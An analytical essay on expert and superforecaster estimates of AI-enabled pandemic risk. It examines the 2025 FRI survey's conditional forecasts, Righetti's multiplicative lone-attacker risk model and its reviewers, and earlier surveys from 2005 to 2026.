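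When the institute published these numbers in July 2025, it already knew that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team. TIME ran the story under the headline *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*. Whether the experts predicted this depends on their full set of forecasts and on what a person claims by making a conditional forecast.

### The risk under each scenario

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
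|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best virology team on the VCT in early 2026 | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening are in place | 0.4% |

An increase of 1.2 percentage points is large for an event this deadly. It adds at least 1,200 expected deaths in 2028 (1.2% of 100,000), since an epidemic that passes the threshold could kill far more than 100,000 people.

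The experts had reason to take the VCT, a troubleshooting test, seriously. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, told TIME that safety experts have long seen troubleshooting as a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups. But the VCT was one of thirteen capabilities the experts considered, and they did not single it out as uniquely dangerous. The study's abstract applies the 1.5% figure to several of the thirteen. The VCT got most of the attention because it was the one a model had clearly passed.

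In its summary, the institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts' but gives no separate figures. This similarity is some evidence that the increase does not just reflect biosecurity specialists' alarm about their own field.

The experts gave a higher risk for a good score on the VCT (1.5%) than for a world in which half of all non-experts can make live influenza virus (1.25%). This is odd, since a good score is dangerous largely because it might lead to such a world, and it might not. By this reasoning, the influenza scenario should have a much higher risk than the VCT scenario. With 46 experts, chance could easily explain the difference of 0.25 percentage points, but it less convincingly explains why the influenza figure isn't several times higher.

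Experts may have treated a pass in early 2026 as a sign that models would be far better by 2028. They may also have thought that a model this good at troubleshooting would help trained attackers as well as novices. Or many of them may have had one number in mind for "AI has become dangerous" and given roughly that number in every alarming scenario. In that case, the survey would be evidence that strong results worry experts, but a poor guide to which results should worry them most.

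The chart of these forecasts shows the uncertainty in each median but not how widely the experts disagreed. The later panel surveyed by Parry and colleagues suggests how large that disagreement may have been. Its median for a similar event was also 0.3%, and the middle half of its answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. If the experts in the 2025 survey disagreed as much, the fivefold increase is small compared with the differences between their baselines. An expert who started at 0.005% and multiplied it by five would reach 0.025%, a twelfth of the median baseline of 0.3%.

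### What safeguards might do

The safeguard questions assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. In the 50% scenario, the safeguards cut the median expert's risk estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. The institute reports that the safeguards also brought the estimated risk close to the baseline in the 10% scenario.

The 0.4% figure is for a scenario in which AI models are proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, and laws in major economies also require synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders.

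The institute's list of key findings mentions protection against jailbreaks and the screening law, but not the requirement to keep models proprietary, and the abstract refers only to "LLM safeguards". The respondents had assumed that nobody could download the most capable models, but someone who reads only these summaries could easily conclude that a company has done its part if it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then lets anyone download it.

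The 0.4% figure also doesn't show how much each package contributes. In the 50% scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the two packages together remove 0.85 of them. If each package independently removed two thirds of the added risk, one alone would lower the total to about 0.6%, and both to about 0.4%. But the total would also be 0.4% if screening removed all 0.85 points and the model safeguards removed none, or the other way round. A government with enough support to pass only one of the two laws would need to know which of these splits is closest to the truth.

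DNA screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, so subtracting the 0.3% baseline from 0.4% would understate the risk AI adds once the safeguards are in place. For example, if screening reduced the risk without AI from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would add 0.2 percentage points rather than 0.1, doubling the risk despite the safeguards.

The 0.4% figure covers every human-caused epidemic above the threshold, whether or not AI played a part, although TIME describes it as the risk of "an AI-enabled pandemic". Respondents gave the 0.4% for the influenza scenarios, but both TIME and the abstract present it after the 1.5%, which makes it look as if safeguards had cancelled the effect of a pass on the VCT. The same safeguards would presumably reduce the risk after a pass on the VCT too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

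The 0.4% figure assumes both a dangerous AI capability and safeguards against it, so it is not an estimate of current risk. When TIME's article appeared in July 2025, no law required synthesis companies to screen the sequences they received. Developers have also continued to release strong models for anyone to download, such as those that Reflection AI tested in 2026. Nor has anyone shown that AI enables close to half of non-experts to make a virus, which is the danger the safeguards were meant to offset.

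### What a conditional forecast claims

A hypothetical forecaster answering the survey in January 2025 imagines 10,000 equally likely ways the next few years could go. In 30 of these futures, people cause a large epidemic in 2028, so her overall risk estimate is 0.3%.

She thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will match the best virology team by early 2026, so this happens in 1,000 of her 10,000 futures. She puts the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if the milestone is reached, so 15 of the 30 epidemics happen in those 1,000 futures. The other 15 happen in the remaining 9,000, which makes her estimate of the risk without the milestone about 0.17%.

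In general, if E is the epidemic and M is the milestone,

$$P(E) = P(M)\,P(E \mid M) + P(\text{not } M)\,P(E \mid \text{not } M).$$

This rule limits how likely she can think the milestone is. If she gave it a 20% chance, it would happen in 2,000 futures, and 1.5% of those is 30, which is every epidemic she has imagined. A large human-caused epidemic in 2028 would then be impossible in her forecast unless a model passed the test by early 2026. If she gave the milestone a 30% chance, she would need 45 epidemics, but she has only 30 in total. To keep both the 30% and the 1.5%, she would have to raise her overall risk to at least 0.45%.

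The typical respondent probably stayed below the 20% limit, because the median date for the milestone was after 2030. A forecaster who thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by January 2031, with the same chance each month until it arrives, should give it about a 13% chance of arriving by the end of March 2026. If she also accepts the survey's two median risk estimates, her estimate of the risk is about 0.11% without the milestone and about 13 times as high with it. The fivefold increase is smaller because it compares the risk if the milestone is met with the average risk across all futures, including those in which it is met.

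A conditional forecast also does not imply that reaching the milestone causes all of the additional risk. Taking the VCT did not make o3 more useful to an attacker. But a forecaster who learned in January 2025 that a model would pass early could have concluded that AI was further ahead than she had thought, and that the models of 2028 would probably be better at many other things, which accounts for part of the additional risk.

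The rule applies to each forecaster's numbers but not to the medians of a group. The three imaginary forecasters below each follow it.

| | Chance of the milestone | Overall risk | Risk given the milestone | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.7 times |
| Forecaster B | 40% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 times |
| Forecaster C | 5% | 0.2% | 2% | 10 times |
| Median | 40% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.7 times |

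The medians break the rule, because 40% of 1.5% is 0.6%, already twice the median overall risk of 0.3%. The middle answer in each column comes from a different person, so the medians don't describe any one person's beliefs. The institute's medians could therefore break the rule even if every expert had been consistent.

The median risk in this group rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, although the last column shows that two of the three forecasters expect less than a doubling. The real experts' headline fivefold increase is also a ratio of two medians, so the typical expert may have expected a larger or smaller increase.

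### Has the risk risen fivefold?

Experts said the risk would be 1.5% if a model matched a top team. TIME argues that because a model has done so, the risk is five times what the experts had thought.

Much of this is reasonable. o3 met the condition before the scenario's date, and there is no reason to think the leading models of early 2026 would have done worse. The experts committed to an answer before they knew the test results, which is valuable because people who have just been proved wrong about AI can easily decide that the test never mattered. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, drew a more modest conclusion. He told TIME that near-term AI capabilities "could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic".

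TIME went further, writing that such pandemics could be five times more likely than "just a year ago". The experts' estimates don't support this comparison, because the 0.3% and 1.5% figures are both for 2028. The 0.3% already reflected whatever progress in AI the experts expected over the next three years. Learning about o3 might lead an expert to raise that forecast to 1.5%, but this would not mean that the danger had grown fivefold in the past year.

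An expert might also have good reasons not to move all the way to 1.5%. She would be committed to that figure only if the one relevant thing she learned was that the milestone had been met. The experts could also have learned from the published results how low individual virologists' scores were. An expert who had expected far higher scores could reasonably decide that she had misjudged the test, and that o3's result was weaker evidence of rapid progress than she would have assumed.

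This reasoning has limits, because an expert who gave 1.5% should already have considered that models might pass because the test was easier for them than it looked. If she did, she can't use that possibility again to lower her estimate, and if she didn't, her 1.5% was too high from the start. Either way, the example shows how hard it is to say in advance what a test result will mean. Righetti, who also co-wrote the survey, largely avoids this problem in his separate risk model, where the increase in risk depends on how much AI has been measured to help people, not on a test score.

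The later panel provides the best available check on TIME's reading, because its members answered after o3 had met the milestone.

| | 2025 survey | Later panel |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | December 2024 to February 2025 | August 2025 or later |
| Result of the VCT team comparison | Not yet known | Published in July 2025 |
| Whose median | 46 experts | 47 experts and 30 superforecasters |
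| Event in 2028 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, including accidents |
| Median risk | 0.3%, or 1.5% given the milestone | 0.3% |

The later median was 0.3%, the same as the experts' estimate before the milestone. It should have been close to 1.5% if informed people had come to see the risk as TIME described it. Only a quarter of the panel answered 1% or more, so at most about a quarter can have answered 1.5% or more.

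The difference in definitions makes the low later figure even harder to reconcile with a fivefold increase, because the later event is broader and so should have a higher probability. Under the later definition, an outbreak that killed fewer than 100,000 people could still count if it did enough economic damage. In its summary of the 2025 survey, the institute says only that the epidemic must be "human-caused", without saying whether accidents count. If they didn't, the later definition is broader still.

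Disappointment with the laboratory trial cannot explain it either, because the panel gave its 0.3% estimate before learning the result. At that point, the median respondent still expected language models to more than double the novices' success rate.

The comparison has weaknesses. The two groups were different people, and opinions on this question vary so much that another panel might have produced a quite different median. The later panel included a larger share of superforecasters, although superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the 2025 survey. Some members of the later panel may not have heard about o3's result, and others may have seen the institute's published 0.3% and stayed close to it.

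The two groups do seem to agree about the risk from capable novices. The experts in the 2025 survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The later panel put it at 1.3% if half of the participants in a repeat of the laboratory trial completed the core tasks. Those tasks are easier than making influenza, but Parry and colleagues report that most of the panel thought success at them was strongly correlated with the ability to construct an influenza virus. The later panel didn't seem to think, however, that a model's success on the VCT had made capable novices much more likely.

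On this evidence, the 1.5% is a poor estimate of what informed people believed about 2028 by the second half of 2025. The 0.3% may also be wrong, since, as TIME cautions, the likelihood of very rare events is especially difficult to predict. The institute's planned follow-up survey of the original experts would be a fairer test of their conditional forecasts, because it would show whether the same people raised their estimates once they knew about o3. If their estimates stayed near 0.3%, their conditional forecasts would have been poor predictions even of their own later opinions.

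## A risk model checked by eleven experts and superforecasters

In his 2025 report for GovAI, Righetti calculated the risk of an epidemic by multiplying separate estimates, such as how many people could make a virus and how many of them would want to. A survey usually records only the final number, such as 1.5%, and not the guesses behind it. Showing each estimate lets readers who disagree with the result see which number they would change. Righetti then paid six experts and five superforecasters to enter their own numbers.

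The model is meant to convert a test result into an estimate of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that human uplift trials are common in this field partly because reliable estimates of rare, extreme events are lacking. But a trial only shows how many more novices succeed at a task with AI, and a company deciding on safeguards also needs to know how much that raises the chance of an epidemic.

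Righetti considered only "lone wolf" attacks, by one to five people acting for neither a state nor a terrorist organisation. He counted epidemics that killed more than 10,000 people, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 survey. Since he left out accidents, states and larger groups, his result is closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI than to an estimate of the total.

### The baseline

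The yearly chance of an epidemic is approximately

$$P = \sum_{g} N_g \times L_g \times O_g \times R_g \times E_g$$

where g stands for a group of people with similar training. N is the number of people in the group who could afford the equipment, L is the share who could make a virus about as complex as influenza in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also succeed outside it, for example by avoiding the police. R is the share who would try in a given year, and E is the chance that an attack starts an epidemic.

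| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (N) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance of spread (E) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

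Of the 150,000 biology PhDs, 30,000 could make the virus in a laboratory, and about 20,000 of them could also do so outside a laboratory. If 0.3 per million of these 20,000 try each year, there is about one attempt every 170 years. One attempt in five starts an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.12%.

The figures for the three groups add up to about 0.16%, close to the 0.15% that Righetti reports from 100,000 simulations. PhDs account for three quarters of the 0.16%, although they make up less than one in a thousand of the people in the model.

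Righetti's summary tables label O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but this must be a mistake. If 67% of PhDs and 26% of the others were stopped, about 306,000 people could carry out an attack. Righetti reports 89,000, which is much closer to the 124,000 we get by treating O as the share who succeed. The baseline risk doesn't reveal the mistake, because it comes to 0.18% on the wrong reading. But that reading cuts the PhDs' share of the risk from three quarters to one third, which would mislead anyone deciding which group to worry about.

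The tables also give two values of O for people without a PhD, 26% in some places and 33% in another. Both may come from Righetti's range of 10% to 70%, since a skewed (lognormal) distribution with that range has a median of 26% and a mean of about 32%. The accompanying text gives 50%, which doesn't fit the results.

### Where the numbers come from

The number of people is the best-supported factor, because the United States publishes how many degrees its universities award and Righetti could scale those figures up to a global estimate.

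He had much less evidence for the chance of laboratory success. In a 2024 assessment he cites, Rose and colleagues asked 12 experts, who gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. The 2025 survey implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for PhDs. His 20% for PhDs is a compromise between estimates that differ at least fivefold.

These success rates also depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti concluded from past terrorist plots and the survey that the number of people still trying roughly halves each time the required effort doubles, so only about 8% of those who spend a month on such a project would spend a year. He checked this against studies of gym membership and New Year's resolutions. The survey's median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the expected successes therefore come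 from the few people who keep trying for at least a year, and AI would raise the overall rate by much only if it helped people who normally give up after three to six months.

To estimate the probability of operational success, Righetti looked for crimes that seemed easier or harder. Of 32 plots since the Second World War to assassinate a US president, two injured the target, which suggested a lower bound of 6%. In a study of 23 elaborate heists, 18 succeeded, which suggested an upper bound of 78%. Comparisons like these can rule out extreme values, but they leave most of the range possible.

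The chance of spread is the hardest factor for outsiders to check, because Righetti relied on private conversations and withheld some details as too sensitive to publish.

### When AI helps

In the scenario Righetti calls "AI Lab and Ops Coach", a trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make the virus. AI also helps graduates write attack plans that judges rate as satisfactory. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would then be 1.05%, seven times the baseline.

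To get this result, he changed the graduates' laboratory success rate and also doubled the PhDs' to 40%, because an AI that can teach graduates would probably help experts too. He raised everyone else's from 0.1% to 1%. He also doubled the share of people without a PhD who would attempt an attack, since an attack looks more attractive when it is more likely to work. Making these changes one after another shows how much each adds.

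| Change | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.12% | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.47% |
| The other two groups' laboratory success rises as well | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.10% | 0.69% |
| Twice as many people without a PhD try | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.14% |

Science graduates account for about two thirds of the increase. They far outnumber PhDs, and few of them could make a virus without AI, so a ten-percentage-point gain adds two million people who can make one.

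But only the first change comes directly from the trial result, and it accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from assuming that more people would try, which a laboratory trial can't measure. A company that ran the trial and found exactly the ten-point gain would still rely on Righetti's judgement to estimate most of the added risk.

The planning test leaves O at 26%. Righetti reasons that the few graduates who could make a virus today are unusually able, so they would probably also be good at avoiding the police. The people AI adds would be more ordinary, but he assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for this. The assumption is plausible, but he doesn't estimate either effect separately.

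The ten-point gain is hypothetical. In Active Site's laboratory trial, mid-2025 models were very unlikely to produce a gain that large, even on easier tasks.

Righetti also considers a scenario in which AI helps identify more dangerous viruses. He raises the chance of spread to 30% and the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic increases only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000.

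### From epidemics to deaths

The expected toll of 14,000 deaths a year is a long-run average. In about 99 years out of 100 there would be no such epidemic, and the deaths would all come in the rare year that had one.

Multiplying the baseline risk of 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports about 2,000, probably because 2.5 million is a mean and 2,000 is the median of his simulations. If the results are roughly lognormal, his range of 146 to 35,000 deaths implies a mean of about 9,000. The mean would be better for comparing costs and benefits, because much of the value of preventing epidemics comes from preventing the worst ones.

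The web abstract of Righetti's report gives a rise in the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.6%, but the report itself gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The abstract's figures match the median answers of the model's reviewers.

### The review

The eleven reviewers answered in March and April 2025. Righetti chose the six experts from people he could reach, but deliberately included some whose published work disagreed. The experts included Gary Ackerman, who studies unconventional weapons, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written on whether biological threats are exaggerated. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the five superforecasters for the quality of their answers in its survey, and Righetti did not know their views beforehand. He advised everyone to spend about five hours, and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400.

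Reviewers first gave quick estimates of how many people could make a virus and how likely an attack was. They then read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and gave a low and a high value for every factor, group and scenario. Software multiplied their answers and showed them the result. If it looked wrong, they could override it with a final estimate. They could also revise their answers after seeing a summary of one another's answers and reasons.

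The instructions included a warning about the "multiple-stage fallacy", the tendency to get too low a number by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. Suppose 1% of graduates could make a virus and 20% of all graduates could avoid being caught. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% who could do both. But the 1% are probably cleverer and more determined than most, so perhaps half of them would avoid being caught, which would make the right answer 0.5%. The more stages a model has, the more chances there are to make this mistake.

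| Median estimate | Righetti | All eleven reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| With AI Lab and Ops Coach | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| With AI Lab and Ops Coach | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The reviewers expected AI to raise the risk about sixfold, almost as much as Righetti did. The experts' medians look inconsistent, because the chance of an epidemic triples while deaths rise by only two fifths. This can happen because the median in each row can come from a different person, as in the larger survey.

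The estimates also become less certain with each factor. The experts' median range for the number of people who could carry out an attack is 20,000 to 238,000, a twelvefold difference. The median range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold difference, and for deaths it is 58 to 237,000, a roughly 4,000-fold difference. Righetti's ranges widen too, from 18-fold to 70-fold to 240-fold.

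Each uncertain factor multiplied into an estimate normally widens its range. If two independent factors each have a tenfold range, their product has a range of about 26-fold, rather than a hundredfold, because both factors are unlikely to be near the same extreme at once. These group ranges also understate the disagreement between reviewers, some of whom gave ranges for the same factor that did not overlap.

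### Is it worth splitting the risk?

Splitting the risk makes disagreements easier to find. Righetti assumed that PhDs are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt an attack, partly because they know it is possible. Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite. This disagreement makes a proportionally larger difference to the estimate of today's risk than to the estimate with a capable AI coach. If PhDs were no more likely than graduates to attempt an attack, today's risk would fall from 0.16% to about 0.05%, while the risk with the AI coach would fall from 1.14% to about 0.9%.

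Three reviewers also declined to raise the share of people who would try in the AI scenario, and one of them called raising it too speculative. Without that increase, Righetti's numbers give about 0.7%, close to the reviewers' median of 0.6%. This may partly explain why the reviewers were less worried than Righetti, though other reviewers had other reasons.

Some reviewers found the exercise confusing. Five doubted that estimating operational success was useful, and one wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Someone who can't sensibly estimate each factor may do better estimating the total directly. The option to override the model helped with this, and several reviewers used it.

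A more serious problem is that the reviewers had seen Righetti's figures before they gave their main estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) raises the same concern about its own reviews, where seeing a finished model may have biased experts towards its numbers. Righetti accepts that he gave up some of his reviewers' independence so that they would be better informed. He also told them he would use their feedback to update the report, so his final figures may have moved towards theirs. Their agreement with him is therefore weak evidence that he is right. Comparing the reviewers' quick first estimates with their final ones would give some idea of how much the draft influenced them.

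The larger survey is a more independent check because its respondents had not seen his estimates. Its median of 0.3% is only twice his baseline. However, the survey covered a somewhat different event, and he had used its answers for several of his factors.

Reviewers would have had little evidence about the share of people who would attempt an attack, even if they had never seen Righetti's figures. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of them seem to have had science degrees. In a separate database of past cases, researcher Rose Hadshar found about two science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. Righetti treated this as two attempts in 30 years, or about 0.01 per million science graduates a year. Plots against US presidents suggest about 0.1 per million, and he chose 0.03. Other methods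 he considered gave rates from 0.00002 to 100 per million, but he treated those extremes only as bounds.

Public records probably miss many attempts as well. They list about eight incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a plant poison, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. If records of epidemic plots were equally incomplete, the model's estimate of the share of people who try could be thirty times too low, and so could its estimate of the final risk.

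*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) splits biological risk in much the same way but gives no values for the number of attacks or the harm they would do. That caution is reasonable, but without those values readers can't use the model to tell whether a dangerous test result adds ten expected deaths a year or ten thousand. Righetti's guess at least lets readers see how much the result depends on it. He thinks government agencies may be able to improve his guess, because they have records of foiled and abandoned plots that researchers can't see.

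## Surveys of biological catastrophe from 2005 to 2026

Righetti had to guess how often people would attempt an attack because so few have tried. Everyone who estimates the chance of a biological catastrophe has this problem, and experts were publishing such estimates long before language models could answer questions about virology. Their estimates range from about 0.002% to 20%, largely because they are for different events.

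### The Lugar survey of 2005

In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts whose opinions he respected. Lugar (2005) reports answers from 85 of them in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* and warns that the survey is not a scientific poll.

For the biological question, respondents estimated the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", with no number given for "numerous". The median estimate was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. Three people put the five-year risk at zero, and three put it above 75%.

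The survey is better known for two other figures, a 50% chance of an attack with some chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five years and a 70% chance within ten. Respondents were not asked for either number. Lugar wrote in his report only that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as" these figures, and Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not work out where the figures came from.

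A likely source is the medians for the four kinds of attack. Over five years these were 10% for nuclear, 10% for biological, 15% for chemical and 25% for radiological. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.75), or about 48%. The same calculation with the ten-year medians gives 67%. Lugar's report warns against this calculation because the risks are not independent. But if the same conditions make several kinds of attack more likely, the result is an upper limit, which would explain the words "as high as".

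People who cited the survey soon dropped those words. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) has an appendix on how others used the survey, which lists a news post whose headline gave a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act within a decade. The experts' median estimate for a nuclear attack by anyone was 20%.

According to Booker and colleagues, none of the attacks in the survey had happened by 2024. They call the experts' predictive ability poor, which seems too harsh for the biological question. The median answer implied an 80% chance of ten years without a major biological attack, and none occurred in that time. Even if the risk had stayed at 10% in every five-year period, there would have been a 66% chance of twenty years without one. The experts' combined estimate of 70% over ten years left a 30% chance that nothing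 would happen. Extending that estimate to twenty years, at 50% per five-year period, lowers the chance to 6%, but the experts were forecasting only the first ten years. The record is clear evidence against only the most extreme answers, such as those of the four people who put the ten-year biological risk at 97% or more.

Michael Krepon, one of the 85 respondents, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to hold up, but a 10% forecast can be right even if no attack happens. He made a better point about who answers such surveys, citing the political scientist Richard Betts: the people interested in the question are the ones inclined to worry about it. The answers also depended heavily on the person. In an analysis by Booker and colleagues, the type of weapon and the length of the period explained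 only 8% of the variation.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to deal with some of these problems. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and disease. Each person first answered alone. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before the institute merged the groups and let them debate. Finally, everyone saw other groups' work. People could revise their forecasts after each step, and the institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

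Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that eight of the 14 were graduate students and one was a professor.

The tournament used three levels of severity. The lowest was a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, or about 80 million people at today's population. Covid-19 killed far fewer. A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The table gives the median probability of each by 2100.

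| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen causes a catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

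"Natural" here means that nobody has genetically engineered the pathogen. An unmodified virus that terrorists released would count as natural, but an engineered one that escaped from a laboratory by accident would not.

The two groups disagree most about the worst outcomes. For engineered pathogens, the experts' median forecast is about two and a half times the superforecasters' at the 1% threshold, nearly four times at the 10% threshold, and a hundred times for extinction. If each median were one person's forecast, the superforecaster would expect one in 80 engineered catastrophes that reach the 10% threshold to end in extinction, and the expert one in three.

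The extinction and catastrophe figures come from a survey at the end of the tournament. Only seven of the biorisk experts completed it, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the experts' median a lot.

The gap between the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts can still change the conclusions people draw from them. Clancy, an economist at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether speeding up science is worth the risk that it helps people engineer viruses. Using the superforecasters' estimates, he found that it is worth the risk unless one puts an extremely high value on the long-run future. With the experts' estimates, one version of his model implies that it is better not to speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare.

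### What the two sides argued

Williams took the arguments from summaries that teams wrote together, so they can't be neatly assigned to experts or superforecasters. For natural pathogens, most teams started from history and usually put the yearly chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35%, which would imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. Both groups' medians are far lower, mainly because forecasters expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to keep improving. Those who argued for a higher number cited travel, ageing populations and people moving into new habitats.

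Historical data were less useful for forecasting engineered pathogens. Most forecasters counted only successful attacks, which gave a rate of zero for most questions about weapons. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or cases in which someone would have used a biological weapon if they could have obtained one. Like Olvera, forecasters with low estimates doubted that such a weapon would suit anyone's purposes and pointed to easier ways to kill people. Those with high estimates replied that technology would let many more people make pathogens, that defence might be harder than attack, and that a few people might want to kill indiscriminately.

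The experts' more detailed answers are hard to reconcile with their alarm. Their median forecast for the number of biological weapon attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, for both state and non-state actors. Yet their median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050 was 8%. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the questions or may have been thinking of another route, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Some may also have answered zero because it was the most likely number of attacks, although the question asked for the expected number, which can be a fraction.

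Recruitment probably explains some of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute found experts partly through organisations concerned with existential risk. According to figures quoted in the discussion of its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in the effective altruism movement worry about such risks. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

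### Did debate narrow the gap?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months.

The gap between superforecasters and experts on extinction from engineered pathogens grew during the tournament. The superforecasters' median forecast fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly. Williams found the same pattern among participants who answered both before and after, so dropouts don't explain it. Participants didn't debate this question directly, because the institute worried that written arguments about how a pathogen could kill everyone might give someone ideas for an attack. It asked about catastrophe and extinction only in private surveys before and after the tournament.

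The format may also have made persuasion harder. Participants argued in written comments, and one recalled on the forum that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wondered whether being on a team had made people stubborn.

### The near-term forecasts

The tournament also included questions that would resolve within a few years, partly to find out whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 that resolved by mid-2025.

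Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
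| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in climate technology, experts by more. Experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts therefore expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only about AI. The same expectation of fast change may partly explain their higher forecasts for engineered pathogens, but these results don't show whether it will be right for biology.

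Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual forecaster didn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. One reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, including some involving biological weapons, and a rule that always predicts no attack gets a perfect score until an attack happens.

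The institute then checked whether people whose short-run forecasts had been accurate gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity, a threshold similar to the tournament's. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the panel gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The institute quotes no separate figure for biology. The forecasts for AI might include a pandemic that someone started with AI's help, depending on whether AI or the person counts as its cause.

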